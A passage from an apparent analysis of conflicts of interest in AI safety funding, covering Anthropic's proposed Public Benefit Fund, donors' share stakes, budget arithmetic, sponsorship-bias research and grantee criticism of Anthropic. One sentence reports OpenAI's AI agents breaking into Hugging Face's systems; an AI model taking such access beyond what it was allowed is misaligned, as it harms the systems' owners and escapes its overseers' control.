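The Public Benefit Fund is the least independent of these. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a limited liability company that Anthropic will wholly own. The fund would start with 5% of Anthropic's shares if stockholders approve, and the board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a set baseline. If the value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% and be worth 2.1 times as much, so the people who run the fund would have an unusually strong interest in Anthropic's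 growth. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but it had not decided who would receive the money or how to govern the fund when it announced the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

The OpenAI Foundation is an example of a charity tied to one lab. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26%. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition that wants the foundation's assets to keep serving the public.

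Anthropic's 5,300 employees may become important donors too. The company matches their gifts of shares with its own, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027. Some may not want to sell even then. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported before the listing that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell.

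Tax law encourages donors to give shares instead of selling them and giving cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains that founders can deduct the full market value of donated shares and avoid tax on the gain. A charity that receives shares then has to decide whether to keep a stake in the company.

Alexander Berger's estimate that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy is less certain than these pledges because, as Stan notes, it came from a model. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe similarly estimated at least $37 billion a year. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that she put the new charitable assets at $370 billion, so donors would have to spend about 10% of them each year to reach her estimate. If they spent 5%, close to the minimum US law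 sets for most private foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion a year.

Even so, funders are already planning for this money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more funding for such work. Semafor called Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new philanthropy. Berger said in a public discussion that it might grow a lot, but he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant. Coefficient Giving therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff, even if none of its current money comes from Anthropic shares.

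### Profit, budget and loyalty

A donor with shares in a lab can have three different interests in its success.

A donor who owns shares in an AI company gets richer when the shares rise. Giving the shares away removes this personal interest. A promise to give them away does less, because the donor still owns them. Anthropic's founders, including Karnofsky's wife, have made such a promise and still own shares.

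A foundation that owns shares in an AI company can make more grants when the shares rise in value, so donors still have an interest in the share price after giving their shares to the foundation. This interest may matter more than personal profit to donors who already have all the money they want and care deeply about their causes. It also affects the foundation's staff. A grant investigator may own no shares in Anthropic and have nothing to report under her employer's conflict policy, but her grant budget, and perhaps her job, could still depend on the company's share price.

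People who helped to start a company may feel loyal to it because they like its founders and want to believe that they were right to back it. Moskovitz said that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". If the company turned out to have made AI more dangerous, they would have to accept that their investment had helped it do so, even if they had since transferred their shares. Loyalty can also turn into resentment. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI in its early years and later fell out with its leaders, so a critic could as easily suspect him of being too hard on OpenAI as of being too soft on Anthropic.

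Moskovitz and Tuna dealt with the first interest by moving their stake to a nonprofit, but the other two remain. They gave up a great deal of money, which is good evidence that they are not funding AI safety to get rich. However, critics such as Bass mostly argue that the field's budget depends on Anthropic, and the transfer does not address this. It may even have increased that dependence, if the nonprofit now pays for grants in the field.

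### A foundation with most of its money in one lab

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion in shares of one frontier lab, and spends 5% of its assets each year, or $500 million. (Good Ventures spent $377 million on charitable purposes in the year to June 2024, a little under 5% of its assets.) If the lab's shares lose half their value, the foundation's assets fall to $7 billion and its annual budget falls to $350 million.

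The funder would have to cut $150 million of grants, perhaps at a bad time. If a lab's models caused a disaster, its shares could collapse just when outside researchers had the most to investigate. Stan made a similar point about Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan argued that independent scrutiny of the labs was coming to depend on the labs' valuations. Something similar happened in 2022, when FTX collapsed and the FTX Future Fund stopped making grants.

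The effect on any single grant is usually tiny. Suppose the foundation is considering a $5 million grant to a campaign for stricter AI laws. If the campaign succeeded, the lab's value would fall by 10% and the foundation would lose $600 million. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $600,000, much less than the grant. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected loss is $30 million, six times the grant. A foundation that cared only about its budget would therefore have little reason to reject most critics of the lab, but a strong reason to reject the few with a real chance of success, who are the ones hits-based giving is meant to fund.

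The foundation could reduce its dependence on the lab in several ways. The figures in the table exclude taxes and fees, and are based on the assumption that the foundation's other investments keep their value.

| What the foundation does with its $6 billion stake | Yearly budget if the shares halve | Yearly budget if they double |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | $350 million | $800 million |
| Sells half | $425 million | $650 million |
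| Sells all of it | $500 million | $500 million |
| Gives control to a trustee, who keeps it | $350 million | $800 million |

Selling all the shares protects the foundation's budget but gives up an extra $300 million a year if they double in price. Tax is a small obstacle. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 shows a tax rate of 1.39% on net investment income, so the foundation would owe about $83 million even if the whole $6 billion were profit. It might have to wait for a lock-up period to end, and a very large sale could push down the price. It would also lose its shareholder votes. US law would not normally force it to sell, because the limits on how much of one business a foundation may own generally apply only above 2%, and $6 billion is 0.4% of a company worth $1.5 trillion.

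Diversifying reduces a conflict of interest most if the foundation buys shares outside AI. If it exchanged half its stake for shares in rival labs, it would have less reason to favour one lab over another, but it would still lose money if a law slowed all of them down or investors lost faith in AI.

A donor can delegate control of the shares to an independent trustee who has no contact with the grant staff. If the foundation pays for an evaluator and learns of a damaging report before the public does, the trustee could not use that knowledge to sell early. The trustee could also vote the shares without considering the donor's friendships. But the budget still falls to $350 million if the shares halve, and the staff know this unless the trustee has sold the shares or won't say whether it has. The donor also gives up influence over the company, which may have been the main reason for investing.

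The foundation could also pay its most sensitive grantees in advance. If it gave an evaluator five years of funding in cash, a later fall in the share price could not stop the work, and the evaluator would have less reason to worry about the foundation's finances. However, the foundation could not easily get the money back if the evaluator did poor work.

There is a serious argument for keeping the shares. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, showed that a charity may do more good by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, if those companies earn most when the harm is greatest. A safety funder with shares in an AI lab would have the most money if AI advanced very fast, which is when it would probably need the most. A funder without shares might face much more powerful AI with the same budget as before. The argument is weaker if a disaster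 makes the shares collapse, and it assumes that the funder will spend its gains on opposing the company that produced them. A funder also needs more protection against going easy on the lab when the case for holding the shares as a hedge is stronger.

### What sponsors do to research

The best evidence that sponsors influence research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the company-funded ones would.

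Poor methods did not seem to explain this difference. The company-funded studies did about as well on most standard checks of quality and somewhat better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions were less likely to agree with their results. The evidence on side effects was too uncertain to show a difference. Part of the difference may be innocent, because a company will pay to test products it already expects to work. A company can also make its product look better by comparing it with a weak rival treatment, even if the study itself contains no errors.

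A lab that pays for an evaluation of its own model is in much the same position as a drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug. The comparison fits a foundation that owns some of the lab's shares less well, because the foundation does not sell the model and may have no say in how a grantee designs a test. The Cochrane figures are therefore a poor guide to how large the foundation's influence would be, but they are a good reason not to assume that checking a study's methods would reveal it.

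Sponsors can also affect which questions researchers ask. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies and found that companies tended to draw research towards their products and away from questions that mattered more for public health. This kind of influence is closer to the worry about AI safety funders, who could shape the field just by finding some proposals more interesting than others.

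Corporate charity seems to affect what nonprofits tell governments, too. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues examined comments on proposed US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' did. Companies may have chosen nonprofits that already agreed with them, but a regulator who did not know about the grants could still have mistaken the comments for independent support. Anthropic's ban on using its fund's shares for political giving might not prevent this, because a nonprofit with an ordinary research grant can comment on a proposed law.

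Studies of AI research have mainly measured how common industry funding is. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked at computer science professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) covered about 50,000 papers from ten major conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and these papers increasingly cited one another. Neither result shows that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may fund the most productive researchers, who then read and cite each other's work.

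### How the donors and their grantees have behaved

Moskovitz and Tallinn have both invested in Anthropic and publicly called for AI companies, including Anthropic, to slow down or pause, which suggests that their shares have not made them protect it. As the company went public, Moskovitz told The New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". In 2023, two years after investing in Anthropic, Tallinn signed the open letter that asked all labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months.

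Their grantees have gone further. On November 18, 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By the Center's count, more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

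The Center has received money from both donors' networks. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists two Good Ventures grants to the Center, of $5.16 million and $4.03 million, apparently from the year to June 2023. Both were for general support, so the Center could spend them as it liked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended the Center for funding in 2025, when Tallinn had been an Anthropic investor for four years. Some of METR's donors follow that fund's recommendations, and METR has also criticised Anthropic's risk reports.

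This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Bass's claim, that none of these organisations can allow Anthropic to fail. Bass also argues that alarming talk about AI helps Anthropic by making its models seem powerful. But if he counts both praise and attacks as help, almost nothing a grantee said could prove him wrong. Campaigning to persuade investors and regulators not to trust Anthropic is also quite different from warning about AI in general.

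The grants to the Center are weaker evidence about how Good Ventures would behave now, because they seem to date from well before Moskovitz and Tuna moved their shares and more than three years before the statement. They show that funding did not silence the Center permanently, but not that Good Ventures would fund it again.

Moskovitz also risks less by speaking than by making a grant. A slowdown across all labs might hurt Anthropic much less than a slowdown at Anthropic alone, since its competitors could not overtake it. The criticism evidently did not put investors off, because Anthropic's listing set a record. A donor could sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still hesitate to fund a lawsuit that might bankrupt the company he had backed.

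Grantees' public criticism of a lab is even weaker evidence about the applicants a funder turned away. Suppose ten harsh critics of the lab and ten mild ones submit equally good proposals. An impartial funder supports five of each, while one protecting its shares in the lab supports three harsh critics and seven mild ones. If each harsh critic who gets a grant has a 50% chance of publicly attacking the lab that year, the chance of at least one attack is 97% with the impartial funder and 88% with the biased one. An outsider who thought the two equally likely before seeing a grantee attack the lab should lower the probability of bias only from 50% to 47%.

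The two harsh critics who lost their grants would not appear on any public list. One might take a job elsewhere, and the other might rewrite her proposal to be about AI companies in general. Others might never apply because they assume a foundation with Anthropic shares will not fund a campaign against Anthropic, even if the foundation would have. Employees' donations could have the same effect, since a nonprofit that hopes to receive them has a reason to choose its words carefully long before anyone offers it money.
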